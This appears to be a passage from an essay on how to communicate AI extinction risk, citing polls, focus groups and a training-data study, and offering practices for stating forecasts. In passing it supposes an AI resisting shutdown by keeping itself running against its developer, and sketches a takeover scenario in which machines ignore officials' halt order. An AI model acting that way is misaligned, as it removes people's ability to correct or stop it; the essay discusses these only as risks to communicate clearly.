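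A British trial supports this. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab measured in March 2026 how willing 3,467 adults were to act on various AI harms. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The post adds that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to win the public support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians. The argument may therefore persuade legislators even if it does not move most of the public.

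Those results predate the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed how people react. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts on groups of American conservatives and liberals (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second described the Hugging Face attack instead, and participants stopped dismissing the future risks as implausible. Focus groups are small, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script and gives no effect sizes. Even so, it makes sense that people who distrust technology executives would find an actual event more convincing than an executive's opinion.

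Opinion moved in September. In a Blue Rose Research poll from the day after Coxon's post, 64 per cent of respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen (2026) notes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions in its AI polling. Soares was pleased with the attention, saying the message "never broke containment until now" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *America's great AI freakout has begun*).

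### The case for keeping quiet

Scribner reports that Huang told Klein predictions of doom are "hurtful" and could scare young people away from college by making them think AI will take the jobs. Huang added that alarmists shouldn't imagine they are doing a social good. He may be right that some students will make worse decisions out of fear, but his example concerns unemployment rather than the worst case, and he gave no figures.

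Others suspect that the warnings help to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the product's extraordinary power. This suspicion is fair when a company is preparing to sell shares, but it poorly explains the warnings from Coxon, who had resigned, and Soares, who wants governments to stop the training. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial, also objects that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it.

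Fear can also make people violent. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. One case can't show how much the rhetoric contributed. But a warning that reaches 110 million people will reach some who are desperate, and it is reckless to tell them that death is certain and nothing lawful can prevent it.

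Doyle recalls that the ecology professor Guy McPherson predicted there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Doyle thinks failed predictions like this have made people dismiss warnings about AI as hyperbole, even though many come from researchers with strong credentials.

A newer worry is that a model trained on the internet's many stories of machines turning on their makers might learn that this is how an AI behaves. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea in January 2026 by training fairly small models on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45 per cent to 9. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Developers therefore have reason to choose their training data carefully, since filtering out the grim stories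 or adding better ones is far easier than persuading people to stop writing them.

### What silence would cost

People who speak out reply that silence also misleads the public. If researchers who believe there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster never mention it, the public will reasonably conclude that they think the chance is close to zero, even though nobody has lied.

Decisions also depend on unlikely outcomes. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI makes the country richer, a 20 per cent chance that it changes little and a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of it. If the adviser reports only the most likely outcome, the minister can't judge whether to pay for a way of shutting AI systems down in an emergency, because it would be useful mainly if people lost control. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, also defends paying attention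 to such outcomes.

Forecasters can discuss an extreme outcome and still discuss other risks. Brookings recommends that policymakers and researchers devote most of their time to more urgent risks but also understand the existential one.

On balance, the case for speaking is stronger. Most of the objections apply to careless warnings, such as those that give a date for the end of the world as if it were certain, or leave people without hope. The objection about competition applies to careful warnings too, because a government could treat any account of AI's power as a reason to get that power first. A speaker can reduce that risk by explaining that an AI nobody can control is no use to the country that builds it.

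### Seven practices and the reasons for them

Forecasters should first make clear whether they are stating a possibility, a scenario or a forecast. People who aren't told will usually assume it is a forecast, as many newspapers did with "AI 2027". Saying "could" instead of "will" is often enough to prevent this.

The speaker should also name the exact outcome and the date. "Doom" is as vague as the "catastrophe" in some of the surveys. A date lets others notice a mistake, but it can make the speaker look foolish when it passes. To guard against this, the speaker should give a probability with the date and explain what it implies. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036 should say in advance that people will probably still be here in 2036.

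Forecasters should state likelihood and severity in separate sentences. "A grave risk" can mean that an outcome is probable or that it is terrible, and readers will tend to assume both because people infer higher probabilities for worse outcomes. They are much less likely to misunderstand "This would kill most people. The chance of it happening is about 3 per cent."

A researcher who expects disaster only if companies train ever more powerful systems without outside inspection should include the "if". The condition shows people what they could change, much as the map showed the students at Yale where they could act. It also keeps people from concluding that the forecast was wrong if governments introduce inspections and the disaster doesn't come.

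Forecasters should present a warning alongside the rest of the range of outcomes, including the good ones. A listener told only about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may not consider what happens in the other 90. If those futures include cures for common diseases, delaying AI would delay the cures too, and people need to know that before they choose a delay. The good outcomes also give frightened people something to work for.

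Speakers should next say what the number is based on, because a percentage looks the same whether it comes from a record of past failures, a model, a survey or one person's judgement. Admitting that an estimate is rough seems to reduce trust only a little. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal hedges reduced it more. Those figures concerned subjects such as unemployment, so the result may not apply to estimates of extinction risk. Speakers who would profit from being believed should also disclose that.

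Finally, the speaker should name observations that would change the estimate. They could promise to halve it if three successive generations of more capable models accepted shutdown in tests they couldn't recognise as tests, and to double it if an AI kept itself running for a month against its developer's wishes. This is the best answer to the charge that belief in AI catastrophe resembles a religion. It also lets opponents argue about whether these are the right observations, which is more useful than arguing about the speaker's temperament.

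### Rewriting "AI will treat us like animals"

As it stands, this sentence is a forecast with complete certainty and no date, and it could refer to any of the five outcomes. Suppose the speaker means displacement. A possibility claim would then be:

> "A superintelligent AI could take the land and energy that people depend on, as farmers took the forests that wild animals lived in, and most people could die."

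The speaker now has to defend a mechanism and the absence of any known barrier to it. A critic can refute the claim by finding a barrier, but not by answering that the scenario is very unlikely. However, the speaker can't use this claim alone to justify an expensive policy, because it is compatible with a chance of one in a billion.

The conditional claim needs a condition that people could recognise if it came about:

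> "If AI systems that nobody can overrule come to run most of the world's industry, there is about a 30 per cent chance that more than half of humanity will die within ten years because that industry has taken what people need to live."

A conditional statement commits the speaker to a link between two events, but not to a view on whether the first will happen. Walsh, who expects permits and courts to restrain AI, could accept it. A legislator may find it the most useful of the four because it identifies what to prevent. But nobody can test it directly unless the condition comes true, and by then the answer may be of little use.

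To turn it into a forecast, the speaker also has to estimate the chance of the condition. If that is 10 per cent by the end of 2050 (both figures are invented), the chance of the whole sequence is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03:

> "There is about a 3 per cent chance that AI systems nobody can overrule will come to run most of the world's industry by the end of 2050, and that more than half of humanity will die within the following ten years because that industry has taken what they needed to live. This is a personal judgement."

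The speaker is now committed to a 97 per cent chance that this won't happen. That includes a 7 per cent chance that AI gains such control without causing this particular disaster, perhaps because it kills people deliberately, keeps them in comfort or leaves them alone. The remaining 90 per cent covers the outcomes in which no AI gains such control by 2050, including the good ones in which people direct what AI does. The speaker also has to revise the 3 per cent whenever either of the two estimates behind it changes. If better methods of controlling AI halved the chance that it gains such control, the forecast would fall to 1.5 per cent.

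A scenario takes a different form:

> "Here is one way it could happen. In 2038 an AI runs a country's ports more cheaply than any human manager, and other industries copy the idea. By 2045 its factories build their own robots, and no ministry can follow the accounts. Power stations spread over the farmland, and food runs short. Officials order a halt, but the machines don't obey."

In a scenario, the writer claims only that each step could happen and would make sense after the one before. If humans still manage the ports in 2038, that doesn't refute the scenario. But if an accountant shows that ministries could always trace the money, that step is faulty, and the writer has to fix it or drop it. The scenario gives no probability, so anyone who uses it to argue for a policy should present the forecast with it.

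The original sentence has six words, while the forecast has more than 50. That is too long for a placard, and an editor who needs a headline may cut everything after "3 per cent". The forecast is also less vivid, since "like animals" brings a picture to mind at once and "systems nobody can overrule" doesn't. None of the experiments on AI warnings described above compared a careful version with a careless one, so nobody knows how much less persuasive the extra words make it.

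When a speaker has time for only one sentence, the kind of claim and the outcome are the parts to keep. "AI could push us aside the way we pushed aside wild animals" includes both in twelve words. The speaker can have "about 3 per cent by 2060, and that's a guess" ready for the interviewer's next question.
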